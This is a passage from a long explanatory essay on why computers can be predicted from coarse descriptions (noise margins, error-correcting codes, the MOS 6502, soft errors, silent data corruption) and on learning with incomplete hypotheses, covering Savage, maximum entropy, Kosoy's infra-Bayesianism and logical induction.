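where erfc is a standard function that falls extremely fast. With the inverter's margin of 0.5 volts and noise of 50 millivolts, the margin is ten standard deviations and *P* is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, or about 10⁻²³ per event.

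Noise has many chances to cause an error in a chip, however. Ten billion gates that each handle a billion signals a second would together handle 10¹⁹ signals a second.

| Margin | Chance of error per event | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Under a trillionth of a second |
| 8σ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.16 milliseconds |
| 10σ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | Under 4 hours |
| 12σ | 2 × 10⁻³³ | Nearly 2 million years |

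A margin of ten standard deviations would be slightly too small for this chip, but a margin of twelve would almost eliminate errors. Engineers can make a machine so insensitive to its atoms at a reasonable cost mainly because a slightly wider margin prevents so many errors.

The random motion of atoms and electrons is one source of noise. On a wire with capacitance *C*, it makes the voltage vary with a standard deviation of √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. For one femtofarad, a plausible value for a short wire in a modern chip, this is about 2 millivolts at room temperature. If a 1 on that wire is 0.8 volts, the charge on the wire is that of about 5,000 electrons, and heat makes that number vary by about 13. If the voltage could shift by 100 millivolts before the 1 was misread, that margin would be 50 standard deviations, so heat alone would essentially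 never turn a 1 into a 0.

Designers need most of their margin for cruder disturbances. The MIT notes mention interference between neighbouring wires, voltage drops along conductors and differences between transistors that should be identical. According to UMBC, some of this noise grows with the signal, so raising all the voltages doesn't remove it. Not all of the noise follows a bell curve, either. The times in the table therefore show how quickly reliability improves as the margin widens, but they are far too optimistic as forecasts for a real chip, because real errors come mostly from events that the bell curve leaves out, such as particle strikes and manufacturing defects.

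### Clocks and error-correcting codes

When a wire changes from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through the gap between the two ranges. To avoid reading it there, designers specify a propagation delay for each gate, the longest it can take to settle after its inputs do. They add up the delays along every path through a circuit to find the slowest. If the slowest path has ten gates and each settles within 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the result is ready within 200 picoseconds. A clock that ticks every 250 picoseconds leaves enough time. The registers, which hold the results, take in new values only at a tick, so it doesn't matter which signals arrived early or how they fluctuated before settling.

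A key press can come exactly at a clock tick, and the register that receives it may then hover between 0 and 1. Designers usually pass such a signal through a second register, which gives the first another tick to settle. The chance that the first is still hovering falls exponentially with the waiting time. Recording the press one tick later changes the timing by less than a nanosecond, and the user only wants to know what will appear within a tenth of a second.

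Memory has to keep a bit for much longer than a gate does, so engineers often add an error-correcting code. A common one stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The designers choose the sets so that each single flipped bit makes a different combination of checks fail, so the memory controller can identify the bit and flip it back. Odd-or-even checks are good at catching errors because flipping any one bit in a set changes the result. The same sensitivity made Section 1's imaginary laptop unpredictable, because its display depended on whether a sum was odd or even.

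In this code, 73 physical patterns count as the same 64-bit word: the correct pattern and the 72 patterns with one wrong bit. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between checks, the probability of a single error in a word is 7 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of a double error, which the code can detect but not repair, is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Many laptops don't protect their main memory this way, but their drives use stronger codes.

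### From atoms to programs in the MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 is a good example of how these levels fit together, because people have studied it at every level. It went on sale in 1975 and ran the Apple I and, in slightly different versions, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. The silicon chip has an area of about 20 square millimetres. If it is a third of a millimetre thick, it contains about 3 × 10²⁰ atoms, and specifying their microstate would take about 10²¹ bits.

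A group called Visual6502 recovered the circuit from a physical chip by removing the packaging, photographing the silicon through a light microscope and tracing the shapes by hand. *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, by James, Silverman and Silverman, describes how they turned these drawings into a network of wires and transistors that a computer can simulate. A light microscope cannot show individual atoms, so the network contains no information about any of them.

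According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, the simulation has no resistance, capacitance, leakage or delays, and its transistors switch instantly. Each wire is high, low or floating (connected to neither). A contributor to NESdev Wiki's *6502* page on faster simulations judged these three states good enough for this chip. Yet Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the reconstruction to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

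Emulators, programs that imitate the chip, leave out the transistors as well. They store the contents of the registers and apply the rules for the chip's 56 instructions.

| Level | What the description records | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | The microstate of the silicon | About 10²¹ |
| Transistors | Whether each of 3,510 transistors is on or off | At most 3,510 |
| Registers | Three working registers, two pointers and a few flags | About 55 |

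An emulator also has to store whatever is in the computer's memory chips, up to 65,536 bytes. Even so, the coarser description takes much less computation to run. Visual6502's first transistor simulation ran at about 27 clock cycles a second, so simulating one second of the chip's work took over ten hours. Ordinary computers easily emulate a 6502 at full speed.

Once an emulator has the right rules for a chip's documented instructions, it reproduces their results exactly, and facts about the atoms would add nothing. Visual6502 calls emulation an approximation because the published documents are incomplete and the manufactured chip can differ from its drawings. This is a fair warning to people who write emulators that they may have the wrong rules.

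A device can also follow the same rules with entirely different atoms. The MOnSter 6502 is a working copy of the 6502 processor made from separate transistors. It runs at about a twentieth of the original speed because its larger transistors take longer to charge, but programs otherwise behave as they would on the original chip.

Digital design protects a chip against a transistor whose voltage is slightly off, but it doesn't protect an ordinary chip against a missing transistor. Jonas and Kording removed the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the games, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The atoms in a transistor can move about a great deal without changing the chip's behaviour, as long as the transistor still switches.

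The experiment was part of a test of neuroscience in which Jonas and Kording applied popular methods for analysing brains to the 6502. They had access to every wire and transistor and about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulation. The methods found some structure but did not reveal the registers, adders and gates that engineering students learn about. So a good coarse description can exist and still be hard to find, even with all the detail.

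### An instruction that depends on the temperature

One of the 6502 chip's unused instruction codes shows what happens when a circuit leaves its permitted voltage ranges. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* explains that this code makes the chip read and write its main working register at the same time, so different parts of the circuit try to set the same wire to different values. The result depends on the wire's exact voltage, which varies with the individual chip, its power supply and its temperature.

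Hobbyists tested a formula on many chips that predicts the output from two registers, a number in the program and a constant that differs between chips. On some chips the formula was always right. On one it failed for 40 of all 16.8 million input combinations, and on another for between 150,000 and 450,000, or up to 2.7 percent. For one input, an Atari computer gave 70 when cold, then 102, and 110 once it had warmed up.

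NESdev Wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* warns that the transistor simulation can't predict such cases either. An emulator would need a constant for the individual chip, a temperature and some randomness. The designers never promised any result for this code, so programmers who avoid it can still rely on the simple rules.

### Building matter to fit a description

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) applies much the same test to scientific theories and computers as Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to cellular automata, except that the abstract calculation and the physical outcome need only agree within some tolerance ε.

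Manufacturers discard chips that don't match their coarse description, so the remaining chips fit it far better than a random piece of matter would. Owners also return laptops that don't behave as described, whereas astronomers change their theory when a planet doesn't behave as predicted.

In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, Ellis and Drossel (2019) object to describing a computer's levels as coarse-grainings. Following Ashby, they prefer "black boxing", because an adder does something that none of its transistors does, whereas the temperature of a gas is only an average. The distinction is useful, but a coarse-graining doesn't have to be an average, and Ellis and Drossel themselves stress that many different physical states do the same job in a computer.

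They also argue that programs really cause electrons to move. Abbott, in *Abstractions and implementations*, calls such downward causation a "zombie idea", although he agrees that users should not have to know how their software works inside. A user's predictions are the same whichever view is right.

### Three sizes of model for one laptop

A current laptop has billions of transistors instead of a few thousand, but the levels work in the same way. Its description can have three very different sizes:

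| Model | Bits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The complete microstate | 10²⁶ | Nothing |
| Everything the laptop could display | 10¹³ | Atoms, exact voltages and the causes of rare faults |
| The user's model | A few thousand | Nearly all of the files and software |

The figure for the microstate comes from Section 2. The middle figure is the combined capacity of a one-terabyte drive and the main memory, since an exact predictor has to store everything the user could retrieve (Section 3). The user's few lines of knowledge take up perhaps 500 characters, or 4,000 bits.

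A model of a laptop that tracks only the stored bits is ten trillion times smaller than one that tracks the microstate, and almost as accurate. Because of how the laptop is engineered, knowing the state of its atoms would not help anyone predict which characters appear, even over millions of key presses, unless there is a fault.

The user's model is smaller than the stored bits by another factor of about two billion, but it is no longer complete. She can't say what is on page 40 of a report she has never opened, although the answer is on the drive and a larger model would include it. Her model is small because she asks few questions, and she can open the file if she wants to know about page 40.

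### Input, output and the noise in between

Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis appeared in the previous section, has also described how a program can be the right level for predicting a laptop. His example is a script of two lines:

`x = 12`
`print(5*x + 3)`

The script specifies that 63 will appear on the screen, but not which transistors switch, at what voltages, or where in memory the computer stores the 12.

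Wentworth divides the world into the laptop, the things far away from it, and the many noisy variables in between, such as air molecules and communication equipment. The noise wipes out nearly all the detail that could pass from one side to the other. A person across the desk can read the 63 but can't detect the voltage on one transistor, and the laptop can't detect the positions of individual molecules in the person. He calls the information about the laptop that still matters to the rest of the world its output, and the information about the rest of the world that still matters to the laptop its input. In terms of probability, the output is a summary that satisfies

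Pr(distant things | all the laptop's details) = Pr(distant things | output)

"Far away" need not mean physically distant. A sensor pressed against the laptop's case might pick up details that a person using the laptop would miss, and the output would then include those details too.

On this account, the input is a fact about the user, not the signals the laptop receives. If she presses J and the key sticks, the input is still her pressing J, but the laptop may register no press or two. A laptop, or any other agent, can therefore be wrong about its own input.

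Wentworth uses "compiler stack" for everything that turns a program into physical behaviour, from the software that translates it to the circuits that run it. The stack should produce the specified output for every input and otherwise affect the outside world as little as possible. Any other effect is a leak in the abstraction.

This explains why the user can't see the voltages better than it explains why they don't change what she sees. The imaginary odd-or-even laptop would be surrounded by the same air, but its atoms would still determine which letter appeared, because the machine would turn a microscopic difference into a large one. Noise between the laptop and the user can't remove a difference that has already reached the screen, so the noise margins, clocks and codes have to stop it inside the machine. Wentworth's account allows for this by making the compiler stack responsible for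 the match between program and output, but the engineering does more than the noise outside to keep the output independent of the atoms.

### Radiation and crowded memory

Cosmic rays produce showers of fast particles, and some of these hit the silicon in memory chips. A particle that deposits a million electronvolts frees nearly 300,000 electrons. The short wire described above needs only about 5,000 electrons for a 1, so if a small part of the freed charge collects in the wrong place, a bit can flip. Engineers call such a flip, which leaves the hardware undamaged, a soft error.

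*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save files, cites a rise in soft errors from one failure a year to one every 1.5 hours as the smallest chip features shrank from 65 to 16 nanometres. Ordinary laptops don't fail several times a day, so the higher rate must apply to a very large system. Radiation causes only some memory errors. In a 2009 study of Google's servers, Bianca Schroeder and colleagues found that about 8 percent of memory modules had at least one correctable error a year, and they attributed most of the errors to faulty hardware.

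A complete specification of the laptop would not predict a cosmic ray strike, because the particle comes from outside. The user can only add to their prediction a small probability that something will go wrong. An engineer adds an error rate and uses it to decide how strong an error-correcting code the memory needs. That rate depends partly on altitude, because the atmosphere absorbs many of the particles.

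Other memory errors depend on where bits sit inside the chip. Each cell of main memory stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. Electrical activity in one row can make charge leak from the rows beside it, and a bit changes if enough leaks before the memory next refreshes the charge. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that 110 of the 129 modules they tested had this weakness, and that in the worst of them about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

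A program's description of memory lists numbered locations but doesn't include which ones are physically next to each other. To predict errors caused by activity in nearby rows, an engineer has to add the layout of the rows and a record of recent activity in them. Newer memory chips track some of this activity and refresh the rows at risk early, so the user can usually leave these details out.

A drive's low-level details can affect a laptop's behaviour too, because drives sometimes corrupt the data they store. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also describes a six-month test in 2007 at the physics laboratory CERN, in which 128 megabytes of the roughly 97 petabytes written were permanently corrupted, or about one byte in a billion. In a 41-month study of 1.53 million drives, the storage company NetApp recorded over 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum, a short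 number calculated from the data when it was saved. The drives' controllers had missed 30,000 of these cases, which were found only when the system reread old data. Someone who needs to trust an old file therefore has to store a checksum or a second copy with it.

### Processors that quietly get sums wrong

In 2021, engineers at Facebook and Google drew attention to a more worrying leak: some processors give wrong results without crashing or reporting an error. One of Facebook's processors failed only on certain calculations. It computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, and files went missing because the software concluded that their size was zero. Google reported a few such faulty cores (the separate processing units within a chip) per several thousand machines.

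*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of calculations on encrypted data, reports that silent data corruption persists in processors and AI accelerators despite extensive testing. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, Meta (formerly Facebook) found it on about one machine in 1,000, and a large AI training run can be expected to have such an error every one to two weeks.

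Defective chips make mistakes repeatedly. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for processors known to be defective, or one every 51 days per chip. For defective machine-learning accelerators running real training jobs, the median was 916,000, or one every 45 days. At that rate, a training run on 16,000 accelerators would get a wrong output about every three days if one chip in a thousand were defective. That is more frequent than the estimate of one every one to two weeks, but not wildly different given how much the share of defective chips could vary.

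These errors are hard to notice because most of the wrong numbers look ordinary. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) analyses 25,000 cases in which faults in graphics processors silently corrupted a program's results. In another 28,000 cases, the program hung or the system detected an error it could not repair. Only about 1 percent of the 600 million corrupted values in the silent cases were infinite or marked as "not a number", so a program that checks only for such values would miss nearly all of the corrupted ones.

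An engineer can't safely assume that a defective processor will get every calculation like 5 × 12 + 3 right. To predict its output, she also has to specify which chip is running the program and, if possible, which operations that chip gets wrong. Since she usually doesn't know this in advance, she can run important calculations twice on different chips, which doubles the computation, or build a check into the arithmetic. When multiplying large tables of numbers, for example, she can add a row of column totals to the first table. The last row of the product should then equal the column totals of the rows above it, and a mismatch reveals an error.

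An ordinary user has little reason to include physical details of her particular laptop when predicting what it will do. But if the laptop keeps getting the same calculation wrong after she reinstalls the software, "this particular machine is faulty" becomes a better hypothesis than any general rule about laptops.

### Timing and heat

Lower-level details constantly affect a laptop's timing and temperature, even when all the hardware works. White explains in *The Elusive Low Level* why a programmer who knows every instruction in a program still can't predict exactly how long it will take. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which contains the data it needs about 90 percent of the time. It also starts later instructions before finishing earlier ones, and predicts which way the program will branch. None of this changes the program's result, but a wrong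 prediction or data missing from the cache makes the program slower.

The differences in timing can be large. White notes that a processor executes a simple instruction in less than a nanosecond, while fetching data from a hard disk takes tens of milliseconds. In Java, the computer stores each row of a table together, so reading a large table column by column can take much longer than reading it row by row, although both give the same answer. White considers the short-term timing of modern computers chaotic and practically unpredictable, but engineers can measure and predict the averages.

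Heat also affects timing, because a laptop slows its processor's clock when the processor gets too hot. The same program then takes longer to give the same answer. An engineer who needs to predict response times has to add to her description the temperature, the other programs running, and the contents of the cache, or at least how often it has the right data. A user who only expects a j to appear within a tenth of a second can normally ignore all of this. If the letters begin to lag while the fan is loud, she only needs to add that the laptop is hot or busy.

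## Reasoning with hypotheses that leave questions unanswered

"The laptop will start when I press the power button" is a useful hypothesis, although it gives no probability for the pitch of the fan. The standard theory of learning excludes it, because every hypothesis in that theory must give a probability to everything the agent might observe. No agent can store such a complete hypothesis about an everyday object, so researchers have looked for ways to reason with incomplete ones.

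### Why the standard account needs complete hypotheses

A Bayesian agent revises its confidence in a hypothesis *h* after an observation *e* by the rule

Pr(*h* | *e*) = Pr(*e* | *h*) × Pr(*h*) / Pr(*e*)

The term Pr(*e* | *h*) is the probability that *h* assigned to what happened. If the user hears a high whine as the laptop starts, she can't apply the rule, because her hypothesis doesn't assign a probability to that sound.

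Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning from the 1960s, considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its main guarantee is that its predictions converge on the true probabilities, but only if a computable process generates the entire sequence of observations. This is an odd requirement. In a record of someone typing that alternates between the key she presses and the letter that appears, the letters follow an easy rule. An agent should be able to learn that rule even if no program could generate her choice of keys.

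Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied a simple case in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything. They proved that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this rule. If someone uses the predictor's own probabilities to choose the odd bits, it can be unsure of the even bits infinitely often. This happens because the predictor reserves some probability for the sequence ending. A version that redistributes this probability learns every computable rule that is always right when it applies. They left open whether it also learns rules that hold only with some probability, such as the rule that a J key works 99 times in 100.

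The usual guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without this assumption. As MIRI explains, the agent's predictions can never be much worse in total than those of any hypothesis on its list. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the agent's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence.

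But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose that the J key fails at random on half of all presses, and the user considers only two failure rates, one third and two thirds. Each failure doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each success halves them. The odds therefore depend on how far failures are ahead of successes, and that lead rises and falls at random, like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. Whenever failures are ten ahead, she is 99.9 percent sure of two thirds. Later, successes will be ten ahead, and she will be just as sure of one third. She will keep switching between the two rates and never conclude that both are wrong.

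### An agent cannot hold a complete model of itself

Realizability is more than a matter of making the list of hypotheses long enough. An agent that lives in the world it models faces an additional problem:

1. A complete model of the world includes the agent, and so the entire contents of the agent's memory.
2. It also includes things outside the agent, such as the laptop.
3. The agent has to store the model in the memory that the model describes.

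If the memory has *n* bits and describing the rest of the world takes *m* more, the world has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible conditions but the memory has only 2ⁿ. The agent therefore can't have a different model for each condition. Several kilograms of memory would have been enough for the laptop in Section 2, but extra memory doesn't help here, because it adds just as much to what the agent has to model.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a second reason in an interview on the podcast AXRP. If someone tells an agent what it is about to do, the agent may do the opposite. A laptop user who reads that she will press J next can press K, so no prediction she can read beforehand is sure to be right.

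One objection is that some programs do contain complete descriptions of themselves. This two-line Python program, for example, prints its own code exactly:

`s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'`
`print(s % s)`

The first line stores a template, and the second prints the template with a copy of the template inserted into it. The program uses the same stored text as both the template and the insertion, so it doesn't need an endless series of copies. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem implying that programmers can give any program access to its own code.

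So an agent can store its own code, but it usually can't store its own current state, which it would need to track itself as it runs. A memory that held only this program followed by zeros would be an exception, because it would have a very short description. But the memory of an agent that has learned a lot about the world has no short description, because it is full of facts that no short rule generates. No agent made of ordinary materials can describe itself atom by atom, since even at one bit per atom, its memory would need about five atoms to describe one (Section 2).

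Another objection is that an agent could hold a complete model and work out only part of it. MIRI accepts that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only roughly. Realizability would then hold in a sense, because the true hypothesis would be on the agent's list. But when a j appeared on the screen, the agent couldn't finish calculating the probability that the true physics gave to that j, so it wouldn't know how much credit to give the hypothesis. For the purpose of learning, a complete hypothesis that nobody can evaluate gives no usable prediction about the letter, just as the user's hypothesis gives none about the fan.

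### Giving probabilities only to coarse events

The simplest fix is to leave the fan out of the list of possible observations. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted the "grand world", described in full detail, with a "small world" whose states are macrostates of the grand world. In his best-known example, a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The small world has two states, good egg and rotten egg, and the cook ignores everything else.

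The laptop user's small world could have the states "starts" and "doesn't start", with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Each state includes every possible pitch of the fan, so she doesn't need to give the pitch a probability.

The danger is that a finer small world may lead to a different decision. Suppose she is about to give a talk and can either rely on the laptop or print her slides. Printing is worth 90 to her whatever happens.

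| Small world | State | Probability | Value of relying on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Starts | 0.95 | 100 |
| | Doesn't start | 0.05 | 0 |
| Finer | Starts and lasts for the whole talk | 0.80 | 100 |
| | Starts, but the battery runs out | 0.15 | 20 |
| | Doesn't start | 0.05 | 0 |

In the coarse world, relying on the laptop has an expected value of 95, so she doesn't print the slides. In the finer world its expected value is only 83, so she does. Her probabilities agree, since 0.80 and 0.15 add up to 0.95. Her mistake was to value "starts" at 100, when it covered two outcomes with an average value of about 87. The coarse world would have given the right answer if she had used that average, but she needed the finer world to calculate it.

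Savage recognised that what looks like a definite outcome in a small world is usually a gamble in a larger one. He thought people would rarely be misled by this, but he admitted he couldn't give a practical test for whether a small world was good enough.

His defenders can reply that the user can test her small world by splitting its states and checking whether her decision changes. This is sensible, but it only works for distinctions she thinks of. She also can't learn from what the small world leaves out. If a grinding fan is often a sign that a laptop is about to fail, a user with only two states has no way to record that she heard one.

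### Filling the gaps with maximum entropy

Another repair keeps the fan in the description and uses a general rule to choose the missing probabilities. The physicist Jaynes proposed such a rule in 1957. Among the distributions that fit what it knows, the agent should use the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add information it doesn't have.

Suppose the user's hypothesis gives the laptop a 0.98 probability of starting, and the fan's pitch can be low, medium or high. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each pitch a probability of one third, whether or not the laptop starts. If the fan instead has settings 0, 1 and 2, and she knows only that the average setting is 1.5, the maximum-entropy probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Each is about 2.3 times the one before it. Physicists use the same calculation, with average energy as the known quantity, to find the probabilities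 of a system's microstates at a given temperature.

There is a good argument for the rule when the agent wants to limit her maximum surprise. If she gives the three pitches equal probabilities, her surprise is always log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Any other choice of probabilities would make at least one pitch more surprising than that.

The usual objection is that the answer depends on how she describes the fan. Suppose she knows only that its pitch lies between 200 and 800 hertz, and wants the probability that it is below 400.

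| Quantity spread evenly | Probability of a pitch below 400 hertz |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 1/3 |
| Musical pitch, in octaves | 1/2 |
| Time between vibrations | 2/3 |

Jaynes replied that the symmetries of a problem often determine how to assign the probabilities. If the user knows nothing about the scale of the frequency, her answer shouldn't depend on the units she uses, which favours giving equal probabilities to ranges with equal ratios. Octaves meet this condition, and they give one half whether she works with frequencies or with times. This is a fair reply for the fan, but many questions about a laptop have no such symmetry. It is hard to see, for example, what symmetry would fix the probability that an error message will mention the battery.

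A more serious problem arises when hypotheses compete. Suppose that the laptop starts on twenty mornings in a row, each time with a low-pitched fan. The user's hypothesis, with its gaps filled, assigned each morning's events a probability of 0.98 × 1/3, or 0.327. A rival hypothesis assigned them a probability of 0.5, by giving the laptop an even chance of starting and a low pitch a probability of 1. Because of the guesses about pitch that were added to the user's hypothesis, Bayes' rule now favours the rival by about 5,000 to 1 if the two began with equal probabilities, even though the rival is useless for predicting whether the laptop will start.

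A different way of filling the gaps avoids this. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers hypotheses that follow a rule wherever it applies and elsewhere copy the probabilities of the agent's overall predictor. Such a hypothesis does exactly as well as the predictor on every question it leaves open, so it gains or loses credit only on the questions it answers.

This looks circular because the predictor is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, some of which now refer to the predictor. Kusum makes the circle consistent with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

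Kusum then proves a bound on the predictor's errors. Take any rule that sets computable lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit, and let *d*ₜ be the distance by which the predictor's probability falls outside those limits at step *t*. If the true process obeys the rule, then

E[Σ *d*ₜ²] ≤ ½ (*K* + *C*) ln 2

where E is the average over what the true process might produce, *K* is the description length of the rule in bits, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. Leaving *C* aside, a 100-bit rule allows a total of about 35. The predictor can therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, over an infinite future. The part of the world that the rule doesn't cover can be as complicated as it likes without affecting the bound.

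The result covers the J key that works 99 times in 100, a case that Lattimore and colleagues had left open for the ordinary predictor. It doesn't provide a practical method, though. MIRI points out that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power.

### Using a set of probability distributions

A hypothesis can also leave some questions unanswered. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a partial hypothesis as a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "the laptop will start" becomes the set of all distributions that give starting a probability of at least 0.98. The fan is always quiet in some of these distributions and always loud in others, and the agent doesn't give any of them more weight than the rest. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

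Kosoy argued on AXRP that an agent can't just average over the whole set, because the average is a single distribution, and using it would commit the agent to definite predictions about things it wanted to leave open. Any distribution the agent can calculate also has limited complexity. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the whole world has limited complexity, which may be false. An agent that uses sets can assume that one aspect of the world is simple without assuming anything about the rest.

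Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, such as "the laptop will start" and "each letter key types its own letter", but at most one complete hypothesis can be true. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of partial hypotheses there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every hypothesis on the list that is true.

### Choosing by the worst case

An agent that assigns no probability to the fan's pitch can't calculate an ordinary expected value for an action whose outcome depends on it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, uses the worst case instead. The agent finds each action's lowest expected value under any distribution in the set and chooses the action for which this value is highest.

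Suppose that the user's set contains every distribution in which the laptop starts with a probability of at least 0.98, and she is considering two jobs:

| Job | Value if she uses the laptop | Lowest expected value | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show slides | 100 if it starts, otherwise 0 | 98 | 90 (print them) |
| Record an interview | 100 if it starts with a quiet fan, 20 if it starts with a loud one, otherwise 0 | 19.6 | 60 (borrow a recorder) |

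She uses the laptop for the slides because the fan makes no difference to them. She borrows a recorder for the interview because the set includes the possibility that the fan is loud every time. The rule therefore makes her cautious only when an unanswered question affects the result.

If the true distribution is in the set, her expected value is at least the figure in the third column and could be much higher. With a quiet fan, recording on the laptop would have had an expected value of at least 98. If the true distribution is outside the set, perhaps because the laptop starts only half the time, this minimum is not guaranteed.

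When the agent doesn't know which of several sets is correct, it can give each one a probability and average their worst cases. It can also learn. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a repeated game in which the learner knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. An adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action.
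3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward.

Let *V* be the highest worst-case reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could achieve. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is *TV* minus its expected total reward. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a method whose regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T* for a large class of these games. Leaving constants aside, the regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The learner doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis completely, because it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses.

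That paper left open when a computer could carry out such a method efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a case where the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. They also showed that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also give efficient methods for many problems that have no known ones.

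Updating on new evidence also takes care. Before starting the laptop, the user might choose a plan that works tolerably well whether the fan is quiet or loud. If she then hears a loud fan and recalculates the worst case without considering the quiet one, she may abandon a plan she had good reason to adopt. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution, a constant for the value of the possibilities the evidence has ruled out and the weight that the remaining ones had. When the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

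### How much the caution costs

The main objection to worst-case reasoning is that it is too cautious. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. In one test, the first of two actions gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism can choose new probabilities at every step. The agent always takes the second action, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first action gives more reward for a long time, because the mechanism could lower that action's probability to 0.3 once the agent switches.

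This agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but each of those agents started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with evenly spread beliefs would also have chosen the second action.

In another, more informative test, one of two actions usually gives a higher reward, but in "risky" worlds it also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which action gave the higher reward, but none to whether the world was risky. The table gives the median regret, here measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

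| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the right prior | Bayesian agent that expects 1 percent risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1 percent | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 (this is the right prior) |

The cautious agent did as well as a well-informed Bayesian in dangerous worlds, and about a hundred times worse in safe ones. A defender can reply that an agent should use ordinary probabilities wherever it has good evidence for them, and sets of probabilities only where it doesn't. A laptop user who has heard her fan on hundreds of mornings has no reason to plan as if it might always be loud.

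A deeper problem is that a learner can have low regret under all its hypotheses and still behave foolishly after events that all of them make very unlikely. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical review, calls the general guarantees "pretty weak" and illustrates the problem with an exaggerated example. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and otherwise expects the worst. It then gets some unexpected sunshine and finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains why a hostile world would allow so much good luck, so it has no plan for this situation and no reason not to touch the stove.

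A partial hypothesis can protect an agent from a pattern it doesn't fully describe. The review uses a sequence in which something bad happens at every position that isn't divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10, which is about 61 percent of positions. Suppose the agent has considered only the simpler rule that nothing bad happens at multiples of 4 or 9. An adversary who obeyed this rule could do harm at 67 percent of positions, but would accept 61 percent if the exact pattern led the agent into a serious mistake at every step. An agent with low regret under the simpler rule therefore can't make that mistake. Nobody knows how many such rules an agent would need to be safe in a realistic environment.

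### Letting hypotheses bet where they have an opinion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) approaches the problem mathematically. Even if we know a computer's program, we can be unsure of its output because we may not know the input or may not have worked out what the program does with it. The program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Bayesian probability handles the first kind of uncertainty well but assumes that the second doesn't exist, because a perfect Bayesian already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

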